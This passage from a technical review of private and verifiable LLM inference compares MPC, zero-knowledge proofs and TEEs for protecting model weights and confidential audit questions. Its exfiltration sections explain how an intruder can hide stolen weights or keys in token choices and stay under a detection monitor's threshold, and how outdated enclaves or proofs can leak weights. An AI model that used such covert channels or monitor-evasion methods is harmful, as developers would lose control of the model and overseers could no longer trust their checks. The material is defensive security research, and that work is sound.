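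The non-collusion assumption therefore concerns the organisations that run the servers. Two servers provide little protection if they belong to one company or if the same government can order both to hand over data. Using chips from different vendors would prevent one faulty chip design from exposing both shares, but would not stop the operators from colluding. Some protocols add a third party to make the computation more efficient, and in the usual design any two of the three can recover the secrets.

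The dealer of the triples and keys also has to be trustworthy. In the multiplication example, the dealer knows that a is 3. If either party tells the dealer that the opened difference was 4, the dealer can work out that x is 7. The dealer never handles the prompt or the weights, but a dealer who colludes with one party can discover both. SIGMA and FuseFSS both assume an honest dealer. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues note that the parties could instead generate the random numbers together using another two-party protocol, which would remove the dealer but require more work beforehand.

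### Why a private answer can still be wrong

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that all parties behave this way. Such a system hides the data but does not prove that the result is correct. At the end of the multiplication example, A holds 2 and B holds 33. If A announces 3, the result becomes 36 instead of 35, and B cannot detect the error.

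This is a serious limitation for the user in June, who wants to know whether the developer cheated, because a protocol that assumes the developer follows the rules cannot detect cheating.

Protocols with malicious security detect parties that break the rules. A common method is to share every number a second time, multiplied by a secret key that no party knows. Party A can still add 1 to its share of the result, but to avoid detection it would also have to add the key to its share of the second copy, and it can only guess the key.

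Only four of the 62 systems offer malicious security. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that one of them, Mosformer, runs about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, or faster, once preparation is complete. They tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

Malicious security still does not establish which model the parties ran. The developer could supply shares of a cheaper model's weights, and the protocol would correctly compute that model's answer. To rule this out, the parties would also have to check within the joint computation that the shared weights match the commitment from March.

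An outsider needs further evidence, because the user and the developer could have invented the messages together. A zero-knowledge proof would provide that evidence. One way to make such a proof is MPC-in-the-head, a method from 2007 in which the developer simulates all the MPC parties on its own computer.

1. The developer plays three parties, records everything each one sees, and commits to the three records.
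2. The verifier picks two of the records at random, and the developer opens them.
3. The verifier checks that both parties followed the rules and that their messages to each other match.

If the answer is false, at least one pair of records must contain a contradiction, so the verifier has at least a one in three chance of choosing it. After 30 repetitions, a cheating developer has at most about a 1 in 190,000 chance of escaping detection. The weights stay secret if the protocol prevents two of the three parties from learning anything by colluding. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the method takes a lot of computation, because the prover must simulate every party many times and the verifier must recompute the opened records.

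### A plateau at 13 billion weights

The October 2026 review by Das and colleagues covers systems published from 2022 to July 2026. These systems use MPC, homomorphic encryption (which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it), or both. The largest model they ran under conventional protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when SIGMA appeared. It has not grown since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion weights.

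The review leaves out two larger models. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but each token used only about 2.8 billion of them. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of the computation.

It is hard to tell which system is best. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems on eight points, including what each system hides, which parties it trusts and whether its reported time includes preparation. Only one pair matched on all eight, and that was because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even those two teams disagree about whether the user's preparation should count towards the running time.

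One system may therefore be reported as ten times as fast as another only because it requires trusting more parties or leaves out more of the work. The authors found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers, but in all 49 something else had also changed, such as the model or the hardware.

Das and colleagues extrapolated from each system's published measurements to estimate the resources larger models would need. The table shows their projections for one token. PUMA uses three parties, BumbleBee combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption alone.

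| System | 70 billion weights | Data exchanged at 70 billion | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparation | 115 seconds | 58 GB | 384 seconds |
| PUMA | 27 minutes | 21 GB | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours | 18 GB | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one query | 4 hours | not given | 23 hours |
| NEXUS, average over 32 queries | 7.6 minutes | not given | 44 minutes |

A model with 70 billion weights normally takes tens of milliseconds to generate each token. At SIGMA's projected speed, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than six hours. SIGMA would also need 1.4 terabytes of keys per query, which would take about 20 minutes to send over the fast connection used in its tests.

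These figures are extrapolated, for some systems from a single measurement. Different assumptions about how running time grows with size could change them by a factor of about two, which is small compared with a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

FlashProve, by contrast, can prove a result from a model with 400 billion weights in under a minute. The prover in a zero-knowledge proof knows all the secret numbers and can run the model normally first, whereas in MPC no party knows all of them, so every operation has to work on shares. If the developer is allowed to see the prompt, as in most chat services, MPC is a poor way to support an output claim. Its advantage is that it can hide the prompt from the developer and the weights from the user.

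### Two servers and a public model

The problem becomes much easier if the weights are public. Suppose a model multiplies the secret number 7 by a public weight of 3. One server multiplies its share, 60, by 3 and gets 79 after wrapping around. The other multiplies its share, 48, by 3 and gets 43. The client adds the two results, again wrapping around, and gets 21. The servers need no triple and exchange no messages, and each does the same multiplications as in ordinary inference.

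*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for this setting with two servers that may be malicious but do not collude. Neither server learns anything about the client's prompt, and the client can check the result. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, and the servers do no work beyond running the original model. A client can use Llama 2 with 70 billion weights while storing 179 megabytes, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run it locally.

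The protocol in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) delegates matrix-vector multiplication. A client can verify such a product with little computation by using a variant of Freivalds' check. For example, given the matrix M = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the vector x = (5, 7), an honest server returns y = (19, 43).

1. Before any prompt arrives, someone picks the random numbers r = (1, 2) and combines the rows of M in those proportions, which gives (7, 10).
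2. The client multiplies this by x and gets 7·5 + 10·7 = 105.
3. The client multiplies r by the server's answer and gets 1·19 + 2·43 = 105, so the answer passes.

Combining the rows takes as much work as calculating y, but is needed only once per matrix because it doesn't depend on the prompt. As in the original check, a server that knew r before answering could cheat. Here the client reuses r, so r has to stay secret.

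In the protocol of Gupta, Katz and Miers, the client checks results against data that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Merbaum and colleagues report that the protocol needs a trusted party for the setup, and that its soundness depends on this party not colluding with the server doing the computation and on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The client also has to trust the two servers not to share the prompt.

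The protocol appeared after Das and colleagues had stopped collecting papers for their review, so it wasn't among the systems that showed a plateau at 13 billion weights. But it doesn't end the plateau for secret models, because it doesn't hide the weights from the user. SIGMA and most of the systems in the review do, so the 11- to 14-fold speed-up comes with a weaker privacy guarantee.

Maverick itself, which was tested on the Llama 4 model of the same name, needs only one server and no trusted setup. It uses an error-correcting code to spread any mistake in y over many numbers, much as Solberg's encoding does with a changed weight. The client can then check a small random sample, which it picks after the server answers. Maverick has no secret r to protect, and anyone can recompute the published data from the public weights. The client computes softmax and the other non-linear operations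 itself.

If the server is allowed to see the prompt, Maverick is fast enough for conversation. A laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 tokens a second from the 400-billion-weight model, and a desktop with a consumer GPU received 24 to 33.

Hiding the prompt as well requires the client and server to exchange messages for every multiplication, so they need a very fast connection, such as one inside a data centre. The client must also store a lot of published data, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck.

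These methods would suit a customer who has paid for Llama-3.1-405B and suspects the provider of running the 70-billion-weight version. They would not help the user in June unless the developer published the March model.

### Hidden test tokens

Pal and colleagues asked whether a user who already uses private inference could also verify it with little extra overhead. They propose hiding questions with known answers in the prompt. The provider can't read the prompt, so it can't tell which parts are tests.

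1. A trusted party runs the public model on many short sequences of tokens and publishes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.
2. The user picks one sequence, usually of three tokens, and inserts these sentinel tokens at random places in the prompt. A setting in the model's attention step prevents them from affecting the rest of the text.
3. The provider runs the model on the encrypted or shared prompt.
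4. The user compares the scores for the sentinel tokens with the published ones.

Substituted models were easy to detect. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while one more training step changed them by at least 471 and rounding the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499.

However, with MPC the provider can still see how many tokens there are and process only some of them. A provider that skips one random token of a 100-token prompt with three sentinels passes the check 97% of the time. One that skips half the tokens still passes about one time in eight. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using sentinels alone with MPC.

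The second protocol also marks the ordinary tokens. The user adds one of 100 noise patterns to the numbers that represent the prompt, and a small program then tries to recognise the pattern in the model's output at each position. A provider that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern, with a 1% chance of being right.

The program recognises the pattern about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at least one check on about 72% of 128-token prompts. The user could tolerate a few errors, but then a dishonest provider could skip a few tokens.

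These guarantees are statistical and much weaker than those of a zero-knowledge proof. The experiments tested cheaper or slightly altered models, but not a provider that tries to steer one particular answer. Both protocols assume public weights and a trusted party to prepare the published scores. With MPC, the protocols can expose a dishonest party only if the parties don't all collude, since together the parties could read the prompt and find the sentinels.

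Pal and colleagues ran the second protocol with SIGMA on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Producing a token took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same type of GPU. MPC has since lost that advantage, because FlashProve takes about a seventh as long as the SIGMA version after adjusting for input length and the number of weights each token uses, although it ran on a newer GPU. The hidden tests add little overhead for someone who already uses MPC to keep prompts private, but they are no longer a reason to choose MPC over a zero-knowledge proof.

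## Keeping model weights secret: from whom does each method protect them?

Secrecy is the main remaining reason to choose MPC over a zero-knowledge proof, and developers guard their models' weights more closely than any other secret. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), points out that a thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it.

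All three mechanisms can hide weights, but from different people. A zero-knowledge proof hides them from the verifier. The prover needs the unencrypted weights to make the proof, so the proof doesn't prevent theft from the prover's own machines. A TEE hides the weights from whoever runs the host machine. MPC can ensure that no machine ever holds the complete weights. The table assumes that each mechanism works as designed.

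| Possible thief | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE that receives encrypted weights | MPC between independent servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | No protection | Stops access through software | Stops one operator, but not operators who collude |
| Insider at the developer | No protection | Helps if the insider can't change the rules for the key or reach an unencrypted copy | Helps if nobody keeps a whole copy |
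| Outside intruder | No protection | Stops an intruder on the host, but not one inside the attested software | Intruder must break into several servers |
| Person with physical access | No protection | Weak on current commercial chips | Thief must reach several sites |
| Auditor | Hides the weights | Hides the weights if the approved code releases only results | Hides the weights |
| User who only sends queries | Hides the weights, but not the model's behaviour | Same | Same |

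### The prover's copy

A cloud operator, a dishonest employee or an intruder who controlled the proving server could copy the weights from its memory. The proofs would not reveal the theft, because copying the weights doesn't change the model's answers.

Proving can even increase the risk. If the provider makes its proofs on separate hardware, more machines hold the weights. An intruder could also use the proofs to send the weights out, by replacing the random numbers that hide the weights in each proof with encrypted pieces of the weights, which would look random to the verifier. A FlashProve proof is thousands of times larger than the answer it covers, so it could carry far more stolen data than the answer, even if the intruder controlled only a small part of the proof.

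### Splitting the weights

MPC can protect the weights from the owners of the machines that run the model. If the developer splits the weights into shares held by two companies and deletes the original, a thief has to get both shares, whether by hacking, bribery or burglary.

The developer loses this protection if it keeps a full copy of the weights for further training. It also lacks the protection when the two parties are the developer and the user, as they can be in SIGMA, because it still has all the weights in one place. MPC would take hours to produce one answer from a model with 70 billion weights, so it is too slow to serve frontier models today.

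### Giving the key only to attested machines

A TEE protects model weights from the cloud operator only if the weights arrive encrypted and no other machine can get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that does this with trusted virtual machines.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. A key management system, which guards keys and applies rules about who may use them, holds the key.
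2. The TEE fetches the encrypted file and opens a secure connection to the key management system.
3. The TEE sends the chip's signed statement, which includes a fresh public key.
4. The key management system checks that the statement describes approved software. It then encrypts the key to the weights with the fresh public key and sends it back.

Only the TEE can decrypt the reply. The cloud operator stores the file and relays the messages, but never sees the key or the weights.

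A TEE keeps the weights secret only if the key management system is also secure. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but the cloud company could then use the key. So could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account, because a single change to the access rules would let them decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The developer could instead run the key service on its own machine to remove the cloud company's access, but it would then have to build a secure service and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult.

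The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND recommends this for the top two of its five security levels, SL4 and SL5, which cover attacks by the most capable states. It sets three conditions for using a TEE at SL4:

- The TEE must withstand physical attacks.
- The TEE must generate the key to the weights and be the only place that stores it.
- The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

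Keeping the key in the TEE is awkward because some confidential virtual machines have no permanent protected storage. On those, the key would have to stay in memory, and the machine would have to stay on.

### Insiders and intruders

Developers normally finish training outside a TEE, so an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before they encrypt them for serving. An insider who can reach that copy can steal the weights without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the copy once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model in a TEE as well.

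But researchers often need to work with the weights directly. One of RAND's proposals would let approved researchers run any code on the weights but each take out at most one gigabyte of results a month. If there were 50 accounts and a thief controlled all of them, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. RAND warns that a copy with 4 bits per weight may work almost as well as the original. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, stealing that copy would take five months.

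The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some believed the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Approved code can also leak the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which an insider could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. An audit therefore has to consider what someone could do by combining permitted operations, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent such combinations, according to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which was written with staff from AI companies.

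An outside intruder who controls only the host, or who steals the encrypted file, cannot read the weights. An intruder who runs code inside the TEE, as one did at NEAR AI, could read decrypted weights there. Even after the flaw is fixed, if the key management system still approves the old version of the software, an intruder can start that version, let it obtain the key, and exploit the flaw again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and recommend withdrawing a faulty version's access as soon as anyone finds the flaw.

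### Someone who can open the server

RAND noted in 2024 that the TEEs in GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that chipmakers still excluded such attacks from the threats they design for. Those chips therefore do not meet RAND's conditions for SL4. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code, so a physical attack on the processor could expose weights on the GPU.

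Physical attacks do more lasting harm to the secrecy of weights than to output claims. A thief with one chip's signing key could use a forged statement to obtain the decryption key for the weights. Revoking the chip's certificate would make later output claims reliable again, but it would not undo the theft of the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing the decryption key only to listed chips in buildings that it guards, though secrecy then depends on the guards as well as the chips.

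### What companies were using by late 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing, so a developer can already buy most of the parts for attested key release. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere announced an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Security Model* says customers need to trust neither Cohere nor the cloud provider, though some low-level firmware is closed-source. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says a separate Intel service checks the attestations. Cohere sells this as protection for customers' data, but the same isolation should keep the cloud operator from reading weights in the virtual machine's memory.

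Protection designed specifically for weights is at an earlier stage. OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) presents a reference design but reports no deployment, and OpenAI is still only testing private inference. A forum post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, estimates a chance of about 70% that Anthropic and OpenAI will both launch private inference services by mid-2027.

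In 2024, RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5, the most demanding level of protection. It called for new devices that would store the weights and run the model but have no function for exporting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Even a well-protected server has to send out answers, and an intruder who controls the server can hide the weights in them. At many points in an answer, more than one next word would look natural. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" stands for 1, choosing between them sends one bit to an accomplice posing as a customer.

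For SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits all outgoing data, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A popular service could send out 20 times that amount in a day, so it needs a way to check what the answers contain. Roy Rinberg and colleagues propose one in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

1. The server that passes answers to users logs every prompt and answer, along with the random seed for choosing tokens.
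2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the logs and runs a trusted copy of the model over the finished text.
3. As in *DiFR*, the verifier compares each token with the one that the seed prescribes. If they differ, it estimates how likely it is that rounding caused the difference.
4. The security team investigates tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain.

This also limits how much data an intruder can send undetected. If the verifier would accept any of n tokens at some position, the choice between them carries at most log₂ n bits. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, a choice between two carries one bit, and a position with only one acceptable token carries none. In the experiments, rounding made more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions.

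On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked intruder could send. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. But RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full file, which would cut the 200 days to 20.

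The bound also requires an honest verification server, logs that nobody can alter, and a sample that the intruder can't predict. It doesn't cover other ways of leaking the weights, such as through the timing of answers. The check would also miss a model whose normal behaviour was to reveal its own weights, because the trusted copy would produce the same text. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, which the developer has to protect.

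### False alarms and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token in the method's most suspicious category. The rule gave a false alarm in 98% to 100% of honest runs of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because that intruder used only tokens that the model ranked highly.

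Their own monitor collects evidence across answers. For each answer, it records whether an unexpected token appeared where the model's top two choices were far apart, since rounding rarely changes which token is chosen there. It raises an alarm when this happens more often than expected from honest traffic. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the prompts, model and software remain like those used to calibrate it. On all four models tested, the monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

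An intruder who knows the seed can hide bits only where two tokens are almost tied, because picking the other token there looks much like a rounding error. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this intruder sent 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers, and the monitor never raised an alarm. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

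With attested key release, the encrypted weights may be in ordinary cloud storage. An intruder who stole them and leaked their key through a few answers would have the whole model, so the developer has to guard the encrypted weights as well as the key.

Cankaya's exact re-execution would remove the rounding allowance that these slow leaks depend on. An intruder could still leak some information by varying the timing of answers or by choosing a batch size that produces the desired token.

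### Copying the model without its weights

A customer can also train a model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. None of the three mechanisms prevents this, because distillation requires only the answers, and all three let the customer have them. A proof or an attestation even helps with distillation, by confirming that the answers came from the expensive model and not from a cheaper substitute.

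Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can send queries, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, and blocking suspected copiers. Private inference makes this monitoring harder because the developer can't read the prompts. A developer could run the monitoring software inside the TEE, but users would want to know what it reports to the developer.

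RAND also suggests making small random changes to the outputs. A proof that the model produced the altered output would then fail unless it also covered the random changes. RAND considers these defences less reliable than most of its other recommendations because research on them is at an early stage.

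## Audits and safety tests when both the model and the test are secret

The auditor who tested the model in March also has to keep the test questions secret. If the developer gets them, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score would then partly measure memorization. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

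Usually either the auditor or the developer has to reveal its secret to the other. An auditor who sends the test questions through the developer's ordinary service has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, it risks the auditor keeping those. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a test secret.

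### Which mechanisms can hide both secrets

A zero-knowledge proof can't hide the questions from the developer, because the prover has to run the model on them. It can only hide them from everybody else. The auditor can still use a secret test once, if the steps happen in the right order:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, the system prompt and the settings for choosing words.
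2. The auditor reveals the questions.
3. The developer answers them and proves that the committed model produced the answers.

The developer can't train the model on the questions because the commitment has already fixed the weights. The auditor must accept only one commitment, though, or a developer that had committed to ten models could try the questions on all ten and present the best. The auditor also can't reuse the questions on the developer's later models, which could have been trained on them, so a pool of 10,000 questions would last for 20 audits of 500 questions each.

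MPC hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. At SIGMA's measured speed, running 500 questions of 128 tokens each, with one-token answers, through a model with 13 billion weights would take about five hours and require about 210 terabytes of keys. That might be tolerable for an occasional audit of a small model. But SIGMA can't detect cheating, and a developer that wants a good score has a reason to supply the weights of a different, safer model.

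A TEE can also keep both the model and the test secret, at much higher speed. Each side encrypts its secret so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and the TEE releases only the result. Both sides have to trust the chipmaker and the software running inside the TEE.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol of this kind that runs from the test to the answers users receive. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions.

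1. Prepare. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, the developer sends an encrypted copy to another TEE, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. That TEE hashes both versions, and the chip signs a statement that the smaller one came from the larger one.
2. Audit. After checking a fresh TEE's attestation, the developer sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces one overall score.
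3. Publish. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that people can check later, and the TEE shuts down.
4. Serve. In June, another TEE downloads the March statement and includes it in its own attestation. It hashes the model that the developer loads and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement that covers the model, the question, the answer and the March score.

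The developer can't secretly repeat the test and report its best score, because the auditor has to send the questions to each new TEE. The user can also show the last statement to a regulator.

The paper's text describes a signature that covers the score, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementer would have to correct this slip, because whoever relayed the result to the log could otherwise change the score.

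The preparation step could also confirm that an integer surrogate came from the audited model, without revealing either one. However, rounding a model to integers may change its behavior. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could rely on an audit of the rounded model when serving the full one. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, although part of the gap came from a difference in the length of text the models could handle. An audit for dangerous abilities could understate them if it tested the weaker version.

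### The cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built the audit on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which gave them no GPU access. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic language.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
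| 4 cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| L40S GPU, 16-bit model, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with four processor cores outside a TEE, so it excludes the TEE's overhead.

Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU. On the same number of cores, the TEE reduced speed by only 10%, though it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Schnabl and colleagues expected the total overhead to fall to about five times with confidential GPUs. Later measurements on H100 and B200 chips suggest that even this estimate was too high.

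An attacker who broke a single TEE would get both the model's weights and the test questions. Running the audit on several vendors' chips would make a score harder to forge, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the weights and questions from.

### Trials on confidential GPUs

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for computing on other people's secret data, ran an early trial on an H100 in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the trial used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public, in place of secret material. The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest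 of the time preparing and approving the computation.

A trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a confidential GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve held for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. These covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

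According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI staff decrypted and judged the responses.

Secret code was harder to handle than secret data. In a simple joint computation, both sides read the whole program before they send in anything confidential. But Google's code for running Gemini is also secret, and a hidden line in it could copy the questions out of the TEE. PySyft lets the developer black out parts of its code while other software checks that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a harmless function, such as one that adds two matrices, but not one that starts a network server.

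The trial did not achieve this for all the code, because Gemini depends on Google's own functions, and Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect those functions.

Google also owned the cloud used in the trial, supplied the operating system for the TEE and ran the service that signs and verifies the attestations. Outsiders can read the operating system's source code but can't reproduce the exact builds, because that requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues assume in their security argument that the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude. In this trial the cloud company was also the developer under test, so the evaluators depended heavily on the company they were hiding the questions from.

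The trial therefore protects well against questions entering training data through ordinary server logs, but much less well against a developer determined to read the questions. Using an independent company's cloud would help, as would letting the evaluator check all of the code.

The technical report gives no scores and describes no step that links the tested weights to those in Google's public service. A Gemini user would still not know whether the tested model had answered their question.

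The tested model also ran on a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues say the next goal is to use clusters of many machines. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. NIST is working with OpenMined to run evaluations through PySyft and expects to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Proving a score in zero knowledge

If the questions are public or belong to the developer, a zero-knowledge proof can support a claimed score without requiring trust in a chipmaker. In the method South and colleagues described in 2024, the developer runs the model on every question and proves that each answer came from weights matching the same hash. The developer can then publish all the answers with their proofs, or make one further proof that the individual proofs are valid and the answers produce the stated score.

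Publishing the model's answers lets outsiders look for problems that the overall score doesn't show, such as a face-recognition model that is accurate on average but much less accurate on women's faces. However, a competitor could use the answers to help train an imitation, so some developers would prefer to publish only the score. South and colleagues point out that, either way, the proof is only as useful as the test.

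In 2024 the method was far too slow for a large model. Proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds, and the prover had to store a 219-gigabyte key. Proving 500 one-token answers one after another would have taken 16 days. FlashProve, which could link the test to the service in the same way, would need about 78 minutes on one H100 to prove 500 such answers from a model with 400 billion weights.

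In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built software that manages audits of this kind and compared zero-knowledge proofs with the alternatives. They measured the first two rows of the table on a statistical model with only 110 weights and took the other two from earlier research on image models.

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Reported cost |
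|---|---|---|
| Proof of every run | Cryptography | over 100,000 times the plain run |
| Proof of 1 run in 1,000 | Cryptography and the sampling | about 317 times, averaged over all runs |
| TEE | The chipmaker | 1.05 to 2.13 times |
| Semi-honest MPC | That the parties follow the protocol and don't collude | 30 seconds per image |

The first ratio is so high partly because the plain run takes less than five microseconds. The paper describes the speedup from sampling as four orders of magnitude, but its measurements of 594 and 1.49 milliseconds give a factor of about 400.

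Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for occasional audits, sampling for a continuous stream of decisions, and TEEs where the auditor accepts the hardware. An auditor can check a proof without being present when the developer makes it, and can check it again months later. With MPC, both sides have to take part while the model runs.

These recommendations are sensible, but the experiments are a weak guide to how much computation proofs for language models would need. The largest model for which Scaramuzza and colleagues produced a proof had 3.5 million weights. The proof took about 7.8 seconds, as did one for a version with 0.4 million weights, because their software padded both calculations to the same size.

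### Lending models

Zero-knowledge proofs suit bank supervision better than they suit secret safety tests, because the bank already has the test data. The bank wants to hide its model and its customers' records from outsiders, and it can do so while acting as the prover.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ZK-SR117* with real US mortgage applications from 2022. The title refers to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The team proved a fairness measure called the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

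They divided 32,768 applications into 32 equal batches and made one proof for each. Each proof took less than four seconds, so the whole set would take about two minutes. The proved gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the gap in the full test data. Proving a second measure, how well the model's predicted probabilities matched what happened, took about 14.7 seconds per batch.

The batches were necessary because a single sum over all the rows exceeded the range of numbers the proof software could handle. A design that added the rows in pairs gave exact results but took too long to compile. The team also found that the calculation had treated a code for missing data as a real value, which distorted both the proofs and the fairness measure. Because a proof cannot correct bad data, they published the cleaning rules that a supervisor would need to check.

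A bank could still cheat by choosing favourable applications. Uddin and colleagues propose using a random number to select them, but their experiments used a fixed, published one. A real supervisor would have to supply the number after the bank had committed to its records. They listed nine kinds of check that the guidance calls for or depends on, and tested two of the statistical ones on one type of model. Their results are good evidence that proofs are fast enough for a simple lending model, but cover only part of what a supervisor examines.

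Uddin and colleagues concede that a TEE would be faster and easier to deploy. The case for the slower method is that the supervisor would not have to trust the chipmaker in addition to the bank.

### From the March test to the June answer

A secure audit does not establish whether the model that later answers a user is the one that was audited, a problem that Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. Each mechanism needs a second check to close this gap.

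With TEEs, the second check is the serving step of Attestable Audits. The user has to verify the June attestation and confirm that the March one came from the right auditor.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the March score and the June answer must refer to the same commitment. South and colleagues propose that users could later challenge the developer to prove any suspicious answer, with either side paying for the proof. This costs less than proving every answer, but a successful challenge covers only the answer challenged. If the model picks words at random, the developer must also keep the random seed, or it may be unable to reproduce an honest answer.

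With MPC, the joint computation would have to check the shared weights against a commitment in March and again for every answer in June, which would be far too slow for a public service. A developer could instead run only the audit under MPC and use a proof or a TEE in June, as long as the proof or TEE could check the same commitment.

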